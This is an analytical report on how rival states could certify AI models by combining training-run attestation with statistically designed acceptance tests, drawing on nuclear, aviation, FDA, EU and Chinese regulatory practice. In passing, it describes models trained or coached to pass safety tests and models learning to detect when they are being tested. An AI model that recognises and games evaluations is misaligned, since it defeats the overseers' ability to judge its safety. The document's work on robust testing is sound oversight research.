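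This calculation assumes that the test catches unsafe models from attested runs as easily as it catches other unsafe models, but it might not. A sensible recipe would address the dangers its designers knew about, so the unsafe models that remained could be dangerous in ways that the test's writers had missed too. This is the same shared blind spot as in the two-legged argument. If the test passed 60% of those models, the chance that a passing model was unsafe would rise from 1.1% to 3.1%. If it passed 98% of them, the same share as for safe models, the chance would be 5%, the same as without the test.

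A failed result is more likely to be a mistake when the model has an attested recipe. Of the 1,000 attested models, 59 fail, and 19 of those (about a third) are safe. Of the unattested models, 254 fail, and only 14 of those (about one in 18) are safe. A good recipe therefore makes State A more credible when it protests that the test was wrong.

### How attestation makes the test more trustworthy

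So far, the example has assumed that the test works equally well for both groups. But a developer whose training nobody checks can train its model specifically to pass the test. If this raises the pass rate of unsafe, unattested models from 20% to 80%, the chance that an unattested model that passes is unsafe becomes 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.686), or 26%, only slightly lower than the 30% before the test.

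Attestation supports the test evidence, in addition to anything it implies about the model. Weaver, McDermid and Kelly, in *Software Safety Arguments*, distinguish direct evidence, which shows that a product meets a safety goal, from backing evidence, which shows that the direct evidence is sound. They would normally expect an argument to include both. A test result is direct evidence. Backing evidence includes records showing that the engineers tested the version they delivered and that competent people did the work.

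Attestation could support an AI model's test result in three ways. It ties the tested weights to the attested run. It can reveal training that closely resembles the test or that was meant to help the model recognise a test. It can also show State B which behaviours the training rewarded, and therefore where the model is likely to look better than it is.

The test also needs evidence that its result can be trusted. Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010), in *Software safety*, would ask whether the testing team is independent of the designers, whether the test cases cover the safety requirements, and whether anyone can trace each test to the requirement it checks. State A has an interest in the answers because it could lose the certificate over a careless test. The agreement should therefore require State B to keep records of how it wrote, ran and marked the test.

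### Does a good process predict a safe product?

The worked example assumed that following the recipe lowers the share of unsafe models from 30% to 5%. Software engineers have argued for decades about whether following a prescribed development process similarly lowers the share of unsafe programs.

Many safety standards grade software by how much depends on it and require a more rigorous development process at each higher grade. In IEC 61508, for instance, the top grade corresponds to one dangerous failure every 100 million to one billion hours of continuous use. A developer can't demonstrate such a low rate by testing before release, so the standard specifies certain development methods instead.

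Sceptics doubt that the methods deliver the failure rate. Habli and colleagues describe a "large inductive gap" between a good process and a dependable product. They quote Felix Redmill, who wrote in 2000 that the choice of processes for each grade rested on value judgements, and that following them carefully did not necessarily achieve the grade. They also quote John McDermid, who concluded in 2001 that the evidence did not support the assumption that the stricter processes produced software with fewer failures, although he did not consider his assessment conclusive. Even DO-178B, a standard for aircraft software, states that developing software to one of its levels does not imply a failure rate.

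The best case for process evidence comes from the same industry. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, start from the requirement that a critical system on a commercial aircraft should fail catastrophically no more than about once in a billion hours. Showing this by testing alone would take around 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running at once. Regulators certify aircraft without that much testing, and the safety record suggests they are right to.

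Bloomfield and Rushby explain that engineers already have some confidence in a system before they test it. If nothing else is known, a system that has run for n hours without failing has only about a 50% chance of running for another n. If engineers were already 95% confident that it contained no critical faults, the same n hours would make another 10n likely. That earlier confidence comes from knowing how the system was designed and built, and it makes test results stronger evidence of reliability.

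The aircraft record is good evidence that the whole approach works, but it doesn't show how much process standards contribute compared with testing, backup systems and years of experience in service. Both sides, sceptics included, largely lack the data that would settle the matter. Weaver and colleagues note that investigators struggle to detect software failures in accidents, that companies keep failure data secret, and that the target failure rates are extremely low.

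Aviation's justification also depends on a depth of understanding that AI developers lack. Bloomfield and Rushby require near-complete understanding of how a system works and how its designers dealt with each hazard, and they leave AI systems to other work. Following a training recipe does not give developers that understanding of a trained model, so it would be hard to justify 95% prior confidence on the grounds that State A had followed one.

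But AI researchers can run experiments that aircraft engineers can't. They could train 50 small models with the full recipe and 50 with parts of it left out, then compare how many in each group turn out unsafe. Chang and colleagues' experiments already suggest that the choice of pretraining data matters, at least in small models.

Attestation would still be useful even if the sceptics were entirely right about AI. Suppose that following the recipe did nothing for safety, so that 30% of models were unsafe either way, but that only an unattested developer could train for the test. A passing model would then be unsafe 8.0% of the time with attestation and 26% of the time without it. Habli and colleagues give process evidence a role close to this. They would judge a product mainly on evidence about the product, and use evidence about the process to show why the product evidence should be trusted.

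### The UK nuclear regulator's two legs

Britain's nuclear industry has used a similar pairing for decades. According to Bloomfield and Littlewood, the safety case for the Sizewell B power station relied on a two-legged argument for the software in its main reactor protection system. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses British nuclear sites, still asks for two legs in its guide for inspectors, *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023). The guide is due for its next major review this month.

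The first leg is "production excellence". The supplier has to show that it followed accepted design practice, ran a modern quality management system and tested every function of the system. People who did not design the system must check it against its specification. The second leg is independent confidence building. A team with no ties to the supplier examines the finished product, preferably with different methods from the supplier's, and reviews how the supplier built and tested it.

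The two legs overlap more than attestation and an acceptance test do, because production excellence includes a good deal of testing and the independent team examines the process as well as the product. The same logic still applies. Strength in one leg may reduce what ONR expects of the other, but "both legs need to be sound".

Several of its detailed rules would suit an agreement between states. If inspectors find a weakness in the production process, the developer must carry out extra work aimed at that weakness. This work can't also count as the independent checking unless the two use suitably different methods, so the developer can't count one piece of evidence twice. A state that had lost part of its training log might ask for a similar arrangement, though the strict form of the two-condition scheme would not allow it.

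The independent checks can also cast doubt on the first leg. If they reveal a significant number of faults, the developer has to correct them, re-examine its production process for similar errors elsewhere, and then repeat enough of the independent checks to show that the corrected system works.

ONR also limits the reliability a developer can claim, however good the evidence. With current techniques, a developer may not claim that any single computer-based safety system fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Supporting that claim statistically, with 99% confidence, would take about 46,000 tests without a failure. Where the most important safety functions require several different systems and one of them uses a computer, ONR wants another to work without one.

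An AI verifier could easily run 46,000 test questions. Making them representative would be much harder, because a general-purpose AI model has a much broader job than a reactor protection system. British inspectors also work with a licence holder that has to cooperate and a supplier that may hand over its code, whereas State B would be dealing with a rival. The nuclear scheme is good evidence that a regulator can insist on both conditions, but weaker evidence about how much confidence they would justify for an AI model.

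### The EU's Annex VII

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, applies the same idea to AI, but more loosely. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, an outside assessor known as a notified body audits the provider's quality management system and examines the technical documentation of each AI system. According to CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, the quality system must cover matters such as design controls, data governance, testing and the handling of serious incidents.

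When the notified body examines an individual system, it can get full access to the training and test data where necessary. It can ask the provider for more tests, and must run adequate tests itself if the provider's don't satisfy it. It can obtain the trained model and its parameters only after other reasonable ways of checking have proved insufficient. A system that does not meet the requirements gets no certificate, even if the quality system has passed its audit. If the training data is at fault, the provider has to retrain the system before applying again.

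After certification, the notified body must assess any change that could affect compliance. It also audits the provider periodically, with access to the premises where development takes place, and may run further tests.

Both halves are weaker than rival states would need, though a regulator backed by courts and fines can accept the weaknesses. A quality audit examines an organisation's procedures but does not connect a particular set of weights to a particular training run, so a provider with excellent procedures could still depart from them for one model. The assessor runs its own tests only when the provider's are inadequate.

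Annex VII also covers few systems. According to *EU AI Act conformity assessment*, it applies to biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, when the provider has not applied the EU's harmonised standards or no such standards exist. VDE, a German engineering association, says that providers in the other seven categories of stand-alone high-risk systems generally assess their own systems without a notified body.

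There is also no track record to judge it by. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amendment postponing them took effect on 27 July. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including the biometric ones, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

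Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish the missing standards. CMS describes a draft of one of them, on quality management. A provider that follows this standard will be presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. Once the full set exists, a biometric provider that applies it will be able to avoid the notified body. The Act would then rely, at least in part, on inferring a good product from a good process, an inference that Redmill and McDermid questioned.

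## Setting the pass criteria

In the worked example, 20% of unsafe models and 98% of safe ones passed the acceptance test. In a real agreement, those rates would depend largely on the pass criterion, so the states would be choosing them when they wrote the criterion, even if they never calculated them.

### What a criterion has to fix

"The model must reliably refuse to help with biological weapons" is too vague to be a pass criterion, because two honest testers could apply it to the same model and reach opposite results. The states would have to settle seven things in advance.

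| What the states fix | Example |
|---|---|
| Property | The model refuses to help make biological weapons |
| Measure | The share of harmful requests on which it gives useful help |
| Threshold | Less than 1 in 1,000 |
| Number of trials | 4,603 requests from State B's committed pool, with no failures allowed |
| Judge | A named grading program, with experts from both states reviewing each failure it reports |
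| Effort | Filters off, highest reasoning setting, agreed attack software |
| Combination | The model must also pass every other test |

The choice of measure can decide whether a model passes. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The best five models got 96% to 98% of single answers right. They averaged 85.8% on a stricter measure, which estimates how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers out of 16. With a pass line of 90%, GPT-6.2 Astra would pass on both measures (97.8% of single answers and 92.4% on the stricter measure), while Claude Opus 5.5 would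 pass on single answers (91.2%) but fail on the stricter measure (63.0%).

Test results also depend on the model's reasoning effort. Claude Sonnet 5.5's consistent success rose from 35.3% at low effort to 67.6% at the highest setting. A developer would want the high setting for a test of reliability and the low one for a test of dangerous capabilities, so the agreement has to specify the setting for each test.

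The states also need a rule for trials that end without an answer. Safety filters blocked some of Claude Opus 5.5's answers to these harmless questions, and counting the blocked answers as failures lowered its consistent success by 4.4 points.

The grader's error rate needs to be far lower than the failure rate the threshold sets. Kelly and colleagues had one AI model mark the answers and a second re-examine those marked wrong. The second flagged about 3% of them as possibly right, or roughly 0.3% of all answers. That error is small for a benchmark, but a grader that wrongly reported a failure in 0.3% of trials would report about 14 in 4,603, and hardly any model could pass a test that allowed no failures. Experts would therefore have to review every reported failure. The audit also covered only answers marked wrong, whereas State B would worry more about harmful answers that the grader had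 missed.

Human judges are not a safe alternative. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) cites research on a British clinical examination for doctors, in which differences in examiners' strictness alone changed about one in 25 pass-or-fail results. The two states could have their judges mark the same sample answers and settle any disagreements before the test, when no result depends on them.

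### How many clean trials it takes

Suppose a model fails on a share p of requests, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

State B wants a model that fails once in 1,000 requests to have at most a 1% chance of passing. It therefore needs 0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.01, which gives

n ≥ ln 0.01 / ln 0.999 ≈ 4,602.9

or 4,603 clean trials, the number in the reactor software example. For small p, the number is close to 4.6/p (3/p for 95% confidence), so a threshold ten times as strict takes ten times as many trials.

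Testers call this 99% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. The probability that a passing model is below that threshold also depends on how common bad models were before testing, so it need not be 99%.

Good models can often fail this test. A model that fails only once in 10,000 requests, a tenth of the threshold rate, has a 37% chance of failing at least one of the 4,603 trials (1 − 0.9999^4,603) and therefore the test. A developer who wanted a 95% chance of passing would need a model that fails about once in 90,000 requests.

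State B can be more forgiving without losing confidence if it runs more trials. The chance of at most one failure in n trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

and with p = 0.001 this first drops below 1% at n = 6,636. The model that fails once in 10,000 requests now fails the test only 14% of the time. The table shows several such rules, each for a single attempt at the test.

| Trials | Failures allowed | A model that fails 1 in 1,000 passes | A model that fails 1 in 10,000 is rejected |
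|---|---|---|---|
| 4,603 | 0 | 1% | 37% |
| 4,603 | 1 | 5.6% | 7.8% |
| 4,603 | 2 | 16% | 1.2% |
| 6,636 | 1 | 1% | 14% |
| 8,403 | 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| About 13,100 | 5 | 1% | 0.2% |

### False passes against false fails

If the number of trials stays at 4,603, any rule that passes more good models also passes more bad ones, so reducing one error without increasing the other requires more trials.

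A false fail hurts State A most, because it cannot use a safe model that it has paid to train. A false pass could harm both states and many others, but State A can at least use the model in the meantime.

Suppose, as in the worked example, that 5% of attested models are unsafe, and that unsafe models fail once in 1,000 requests and safe ones once in 10,000. If State B allowed one failure instead of none in a test of 4,603 trials, it would reject about 276 fewer safe models and pass about 2.3 more unsafe ones for every 1,000 models tested, a ratio of 120 to 1. The looser rule is therefore better only if the state thinks passing an unsafe model is less than 120 times as bad as rejecting a safe one.

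State A, whose own model is awaiting certification, might set the figure at 20. State B loses little when a rival's safe model goes unused, and may even gain, so it might set the figure at 1,000. The two states could therefore accept every number in the table and still want different rules.

An agreement that binds both states reduces the conflict, because a criterion that State B makes too strict will also hold up State B's own models. This works best when the two are about equally advanced. A state that is well behind loses less from a strict criterion, so it may favour one. It also helps to settle the criterion before either side knows whose model it will reject first.

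How the tests are combined also affects the error rate. If a model must pass ten tests, and each wrongly rejects 14% of safe models independently of the others, a safe model has a 79% chance of failing at least one. Under the rule that allows five failures in about 13,100 trials, that chance falls to about 2%. An overall score would keep these false fails from accumulating, but good results could then hide a terrible one. A model that refused every harmful request in nine categories and half of those about biological weapons would average 95%. For dangers this serious, the states would do better to require a pass on every test and pay for enough trials to make that fair to safe models.

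### When trials are not independent

The arithmetic treats each trial as a new chance to find a failure. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, worked out what happens when that is wrong, using a reactor protection system as their example. Their model adds a second number, λ, the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. The chance of n clean trials becomes

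(1 − p) × (1 − (1 − λ)p/(1 − p))ⁿ⁻¹

When λ = p, one failure doesn't make the next more likely, and the formula reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ. When λ is larger and the overall failure rate is the same, failures come in bursts, so the test is less likely to encounter any.

| Chance that a failure follows a failure (λ) | Average length of a burst | Chance that a model failing 1 in 1,000 passes 4,603 trials |
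|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (independent) | 1 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 63% |
| 1 | Endless | 99.9% |

In the last row, further trials are useless because the system either fails from the start or does not fail during the test, however long the test lasts.

Salako and Zhao then considered assessors who mostly trusted the independence assumption but saw a 5% chance that failures were positively correlated. They calculated the lowest confidence in the system that was consistent with each assessor's beliefs. As clean trials accumulated, this confidence rose at first, nearly matching the usual calculation, then peaked and declined towards zero. As in Littlewood and Wright's examples, a long clean record also made it more likely that the test was missing failures.

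This worst case suggests that after a certain point State B should stop adding trials and check the test itself, for instance by running it on a model that both sides know to be bad. Because it is a worst case, it does not mean that State B should grow more suspicious with every clean trial. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), a sequel by Salako and Zhao, extends the method to tests with some failures. In some scenarios, an assessor was more confident after a few failures than after a perfect record, although each additional failure generally required much more testing to support the same claim.

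An AI model usually starts afresh with each question, so failures that cluster in time are less of a concern than failures that cluster on similar questions. *Humanity's First Exam* shows the effect of repeating the same question. GPT-6.2 Astra answered correctly 97.8% of the time on a single try and four times in a row 97.5% of the time. If repeats were independent, the second figure would be about 91%. The model nearly always got a given question right or nearly always got it wrong, so asking it again told the testers little.

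Close variants were much more informative. Among the 12 best models, the correlation between results within a family of variants was only 0.09 to 0.20. A standard formula from survey statistics estimates the equivalent number of independent trials by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each family and ρ is the correlation within it. With families of four and ρ = 0.2, the divisor is 1.6, so State B would need roughly 7,400 trials to match 4,603 independent ones. These were simple puzzles, and results on harmful requests built from one attack template might be more strongly correlated. State B could estimate the correlation from earlier models and adjust the number of trials.

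### Unrepresentative questions and very rare harms

Independent trials can still mislead if their mix of situations differs from real use. Suppose a model fails once in 10,000 short questions and once in 100 long tasks. If long tasks make up 1% of the test, the model fails about once in 5,000 trials and has a 40% chance of passing 4,603 of them without a failure. If long tasks make up half of real use, it will fail about once in 200 requests, 25 times as often as in the test. Running more trials with the same mix would not reveal this higher failure rate.

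The relevant differences can be hard to spot in advance. One of Kelly and colleagues' families was a spatial puzzle with four variants, which manual checks had found to follow the same logic. The models gave wrong answers to one variant 78 times out of 108 (72%), but to the other three only 11 times out of 324. A tester who wrote only those three would have estimated the failure rate at about 3%.

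Some harms are too rare for any test of this kind. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) discusses a calculation by the RAND Corporation. American drivers have about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a fatality.

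An AI model that handled 100 million requests a day and did something catastrophic once in a billion requests would do it about every ten days. Ruling out that rate with 99% confidence would take 4.6 billion trials without a catastrophic action. The output alone would cost about $184 million at the price of Claude Fable 5.2, with answers of 1,000 tokens. A state might pay that, but nobody could write 4.6 billion realistic situations or find a judge accurate enough to mark the answers.

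For catastrophic harms, the states would probably have to test something easier to measure than the rate of harm. They could test whether the model can cause the harm at all, or measure a more common warning sign, such as how often it takes a forbidden shortcut in an audit. They would then have to assume how the test result relates to the rate of catastrophes.

### China's numerical standard

China already has a standard that sets numerical limits for both training data and model outputs. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), numbered GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It succeeds TC260-003, a 2024 technical document, and applies to services offered to the public. It lists 31 risks, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, discrimination, infringement of intellectual property,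 and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine.

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass line |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data, before and after collection | Random sample, size not given | At most 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Filtered training data, by hand | 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Filtered training data, by keyword or classifier | 10% of the data for each type | At least 98% acceptable |
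| Model outputs, by hand | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Model outputs, by keyword or classifier | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

A provider must obtain every listed result except a few optional ones, so clean data does not make up for bad outputs, or vice versa. The two-condition certificate follows the same logic. It also makes sense to pair the last two rows, because a model could pass a refusal test by refusing everything.

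The percentages apply to the sample, with no allowance for chance. A model that would refuse 93% of forbidden questions in the long run has about a 10% chance of passing by refusing at least 95% of a sample of 300. One that would refuse 97% has about a 2% chance of failing.

The 90% pass mark for outputs is also an average over all 31 risks. A question bank must contain at least 2,000 questions, including at least 50 on each political or discrimination risk and 20 on each of the others. If a provider included only 50 on terrorism and extremism, its model could answer all of them unacceptably and lose only about 2.5 percentage points. The refusal test might catch such a model, but it requires only 20 questions per risk in a bank of 500.

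The Chinese standard is vaguest about who judges the answers and how hard testers must try to elicit bad ones. The provider compiles the question bank and writes the rules for deciding which answers are unacceptable. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, Bit Wise's analysis of the 2024 draft, explains that developers can run the tests themselves or hire an agency, and that practically all run them themselves. It also notes that the question-bank tests involve no red teaming (deliberate attempts to trick the model into a bad answer), although other Chinese standards may cover some of this. An anonymous technology worker quoted there argues that companies could hide non-compliant training data from regulators.

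CSET, the Georgetown University centre that translated the final text, says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release models so quickly. The standard mainly covers political and social content. In the earlier TC260-003, developers were told to pay attention to longer-term dangers such as self-replication and help with biological weapons. Bit Wise notes that the draft dropped this passage, and the final list of 31 risks does not mention these dangers either.

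Chinese authorities have the final say on a model. They test it themselves before its release, and their tests may differ from those in the standard. Bit Wise reports advice from NetEase, a Chinese technology company, that provincial regulators often expect more than the published minimum, so a developer should prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions and show a refusal rate of at least 97%. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* quotes a developer whose model failed the first time for a reason that "wasn't very clear" and passed the second time, after months of guessing and asking other companies. Rival states could hardly work this way, because State A would take an unexplained failure for sabotage.

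Companies can prepare their models for a test whose format is known. Telecomlive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies* summarises a Wall Street Journal report by Stu Woo on agencies that coach companies to get their chatbots through the 2,000-question test. The models may also be learning to recognise tests. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported in June that Chinese models had gone in a few months from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American ones. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, lists Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among these Chinese models.

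Numerical limits have not led to many published test results. China Economic Review (2026), in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, cites a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021. Only 31 had a published safety result for that specific model, and only nine had one by launch. The companies may have run other tests privately. Chen (2026) reported in July, in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, that Chinese authorities had begun building a state-led benchmark that covers data leaks and false answers, among other concerns.

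### Company thresholds without numbers

Leading AI companies' safety frameworks deal with catastrophes but seldom contain a number that a verifier could check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that most companies set a danger threshold in words such as "meaningful uplift", without specifying how much uplift is meaningful. None set a measurable target for safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%.

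Only a few definitions of danger included numbers. OpenAI set one threshold at the point where AI systems produce a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months. xAI defined catastrophic misuse as causing more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not specify how likely such harm would have to be before it became unacceptable.

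The frameworks also leave a lot to the company's discretion. Most use phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development, and several measure a model's risk relative to what competitors have released. If two states used a relative threshold, each could cite the other's most dangerous model to justify its own.

Two rivals need a pass criterion whose result both will accept even when one of them dislikes it, so an imperfect numerical criterion with a fixed date for revision is probably better than a well-worded but vague one. A company acting alone can reasonably keep its criterion vague and revise its judgement as it learns, because nobody has much experience of the capabilities in question and a number chosen too early could measure the wrong thing.

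China's standard sets exact limits for content that is fairly easy to count. The company frameworks describe the worst dangers but mostly don't quantify them, so two states that wanted exact limits for those dangers would have little published work to copy.

### Whether strong attestation should lower the bar

If attested models are safer on average, State B could arguably ask less of the acceptance test. Zhao and colleagues show how to calculate the difference. An assessor starts with probability θ that a system meets a strict goal, a failure rate of at most ε, and wants to reach confidence c that the rate is no higher than a looser bound b. The assessor makes the most pessimistic assumption those beliefs allow, which is that a system that meets the goal only just meets it, and that one that misses it fails just more often than b. The number of clean trials needed is then

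n = ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / ln[(1 − ε) / (1 − b)]

If an assessor is already 90% confident that self-driving cars are 100 times safer than human drivers, the 275 million miles in RAND's calculation drop to 69 million. With only 10% prior confidence, the figure rises to 476 million.

In the worked example, the goal is 1 failure in 10,000 requests and the bound is 1 in 1,000. Of the attested models, 95% were safe, compared with 70% of the unattested ones. By the same formula, State B would need about 1,830 clean trials to reach 99% confidence in an attested model and 4,160 for an unattested one. The shorter test would wrongly reject about 17% of models that fail once in 10,000 requests, and the longer one 34%.

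The states would not have to agree on a complete set of odds. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) ask an assessor only for the probability that the failure rate lies in each of a few ranges, then find the least favourable conclusion consistent with those answers. They list the quality of the development process as one kind of evidence that could support these probabilities.

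The 95% figure is the weak point, because nobody has measured it for any recipe. If the true figure were 70%, State B would be only about 92% confident after 1,830 clean trials instead of 99%, and its doubt would be nearly eight times what it had agreed to accept. The shorter test would also be less likely to catch dangers that the recipe's designers had overlooked.

State B would also gain little if the tests are automated. The 2,330 trials it would save cost less than $100 in output tokens, assuming 1,000 tokens per trial at Claude Fable 5.2's price. If State A's real complaint is false fails, it could run about 13,100 trials and allow five failures, which would nearly eliminate false fails for a model that good without relying on the recipe.

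Loosening the pass criterion makes more sense where trials are hard to run, as in a biology study in which participants work with the model for many hours and the testers can recruit only a few dozen of them. The UK's nuclear regulator similarly expects less of one leg of a safety case when the other is strong, provided that both are sound. Two states could agree that an attested model needs a smaller expert study, but they would have to write the smaller size into the criterion before training began, because otherwise State A would ask for the concession only after its model had failed.

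## What happens when a compliant run fails the test

Suppose State A followed the recipe and its attestation shows no violations, but its model failed the acceptance test. State B refuses to certify the model, but the two states still have to decide what to do with the weights, whether State A may try again, and whether either of them can keep using the recipe. These decisions depend on why the model failed.

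### Three readings of a failure

A compliant run may fail because the test wrongly flagged a safe model, because a generally sound recipe happened to produce an unsafe one, or because the recipe is faulty and often produces unsafe models.

In the earlier worked example, 40 of the 59 attested models that fail (about 68%) are unsafe, so roughly a third of failures are false alarms. That example assumed states knew that the recipe yields unsafe models 5% of the time, but real states would be unsure. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that the recipe is faulty and yields unsafe models half the time. A sound recipe would then fail the test in 5.9% of runs and a faulty one in 41% (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.02). Bayes' rule gives the probability of each explanation for the latest failure.

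| Reading | After one failed run | After a second run also fails |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm: the model is safe | 19% | 7% |
| Unlucky run: the model is unsafe, the recipe sound | 38% | 11% |
| Faulty recipe: the model is unsafe, and so is much else the recipe produces | 43% | 82% |

After one failure, the states can't confidently tell whether the recipe or the test is at fault. After two, they should mostly blame the recipe, provided the test's mistakes on different models are independent. A broken grader could fail every model it marks, so after repeated failures State B should also run the test on an older model that both states consider safe.

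Drug makers face a similar problem when a batch fails a laboratory test. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022) sets out an order of investigation. The laboratory first checks its own work, including the calculations and instruments, if possible before discarding the material it tested. If it finds no error, the manufacturer reviews how it made the batch. The manufacturer has to finish the investigation even if it has already rejected the batch, because other batches may share the fault.

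State B could follow the same order. It would confirm that it had tested the right weights at the agreed settings and have experts re-mark the answers that the grader marked as failures. If the model still failed, State A would search its training log and data for a cause.

What the states do next depends on what they find.

| Response | When it makes sense | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Retest the same weights | The test may have been wrong | An unsafe model eventually passes by luck |
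| Repair the model with more training | Somebody has found the cause | The training hides the fault from the test |
| Rerun the recipe | The recipe is sound and the run was unlucky | Repeated runs conceal a faulty recipe |
| Restrict the model's use | The failure concerns only some uses | State A lifts the restriction later |
| Seal the weights in storage | The cause is still unknown | Somebody steals or secretly uses them |
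| Delete the weights | The model is too dangerous to keep | A hidden copy survives, or useful evidence is lost |
| Suspend the recipe | Several runs have failed, or one failure has a cause in the recipe | Both states lose a recipe that may be sound |

### Retesting the same weights

State A will probably begin by asking for another test. Suppose the agreement lets a model take up to five tests and certifies it if it passes any of them. If the results are independent, an unsafe model gets through with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, instead of 20%. Nearly every safe model gets through as well. The chance that a certified model is unsafe becomes

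0.05 × 0.67 / (0.05 × 0.67 + 0.95) ≈ 3.4%

compared with 1.1% when each model has one attempt. For every 1,000 models, the extra attempts rescue 19 safe models and let through about 24 more unsafe ones. A model that passes only on a retest is therefore more likely to be unsafe than safe.

FDA inspectors have found drug companies repeating a test until a batch passed and then ignoring the failures. FDA calls this practice "testing into compliance" and considers it unscientific. A company should set the maximum number of retests in advance and not change it in response to the results. It must report every result, and a passing retest can replace a failure only if an investigation finds a specific laboratory error.

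Averaging the results is no better. Suppose a drug should contain between 90% and 110% of the labelled dose, and a batch measures 89%, then 90%, then 91%. The average of 90% is acceptable, but the retests tend to confirm that the batch is weak.

An unexplained failure can be a false alarm. In FDA's example, a batch measures 89.5% against a minimum of 90%, and seven retests all fall between 98.8% and 99.1%. If a full investigation finds nothing wrong in the laboratory or the factory, the company might reasonably release the batch, though FDA wants it to err on the side of caution.

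Two states could adopt a similar rule for AI models by requiring a failed model to pass several more tests without failing any. In the worked example, a model that fails once and then passes three independent tests still has a 1.8% chance of being unsafe. After four passes, the chance falls to 0.4%, lower than for a model that passed at the first attempt. Requiring four passes would clear about 92% of the safe models that had failed (0.98⁴) and only 0.16% of the unsafe ones (0.2⁴).

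The weak point of this rule is that the retests may not be independent. A test with new questions from the same pool, marked by the same grader, is likely to miss whatever the last one missed, so an unsafe model that passes once may pass four times. The retests would be more convincing if a separate team wrote them and a different grader marked them. The FDA likewise often wants a second analyst to do the retest.

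### Starting the recipe again

State A could instead abandon the model and start a new run. With exact arithmetic, the new run needs a different random seed, or it will reproduce the failed weights.

If both states know that 5% of the recipe's models are unsafe, earlier failures don't change the chance that the next model is unsafe. A model that passes has a 1.1% chance of being unsafe, whether it came from the first run or the third. The failed runs waste a lot of money but don't make the certificate less trustworthy. Retests do make it less trustworthy, because they give the same unsafe model more chances to pass, whereas a rerun replaces it.

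If the recipe is in doubt, each failure is evidence against it, and a later pass does not cancel that evidence. If the chance of a faulty recipe starts at 10%, as before, it rises quickly with each failure.

| Failed runs before the first pass | Chance the recipe is faulty, before the run that passes | Chance the passing model is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 2.1% |
| 1 | 44% | 6.2% |
| 2 | 84% | 13% |
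| 3 | 97% | 16% |

The third row comes from multiplying each recipe's prior by its chance of two failures. The results are 0.9 × 0.059² ≈ 0.0031 for a sound recipe and 0.1 × 0.41² ≈ 0.0168 for a faulty one, so after two failures the recipe is about five times as likely to be faulty as sound. A passing model is unsafe 1.1% of the time if its recipe is sound and 17% of the time if it is faulty. Weighting these rates by how likely each recipe is and how often its models pass gives a 13% chance that a model that passes after two failures is unsafe.

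The third model's attestation and test results would look exactly like those of a model that passed on its first attempt. If State A concealed the two failed runs, State B would estimate the risk at about 2% when the correct estimate is 13%.

### The register of runs

The states therefore need a register of every run State A starts with the recipe, including those whose models fail the test. State A should enter each run when it publishes its commitments to the data and code, before training begins. If it could wait until it knew how the model turned out, it could register only the successes.

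The register should also include abandoned runs. The recipe requires internal tests during training, so State A will often expect a failure and could stop the run before State B tests the model. Some runs will stop for innocent reasons, such as hardware faults. The entry for an abandoned run should give the reason for stopping and the latest internal test scores, so that State B can judge whether State A stopped it to avoid a failed test.

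Choosing among saved versions of the weights raises the same problem within a single run. A developer who saves 20 versions late in training, tests them privately and submits the best has in effect tried 20 models. The recipe should specify in advance which version is final. The register should also include retests and repairs, with their results.

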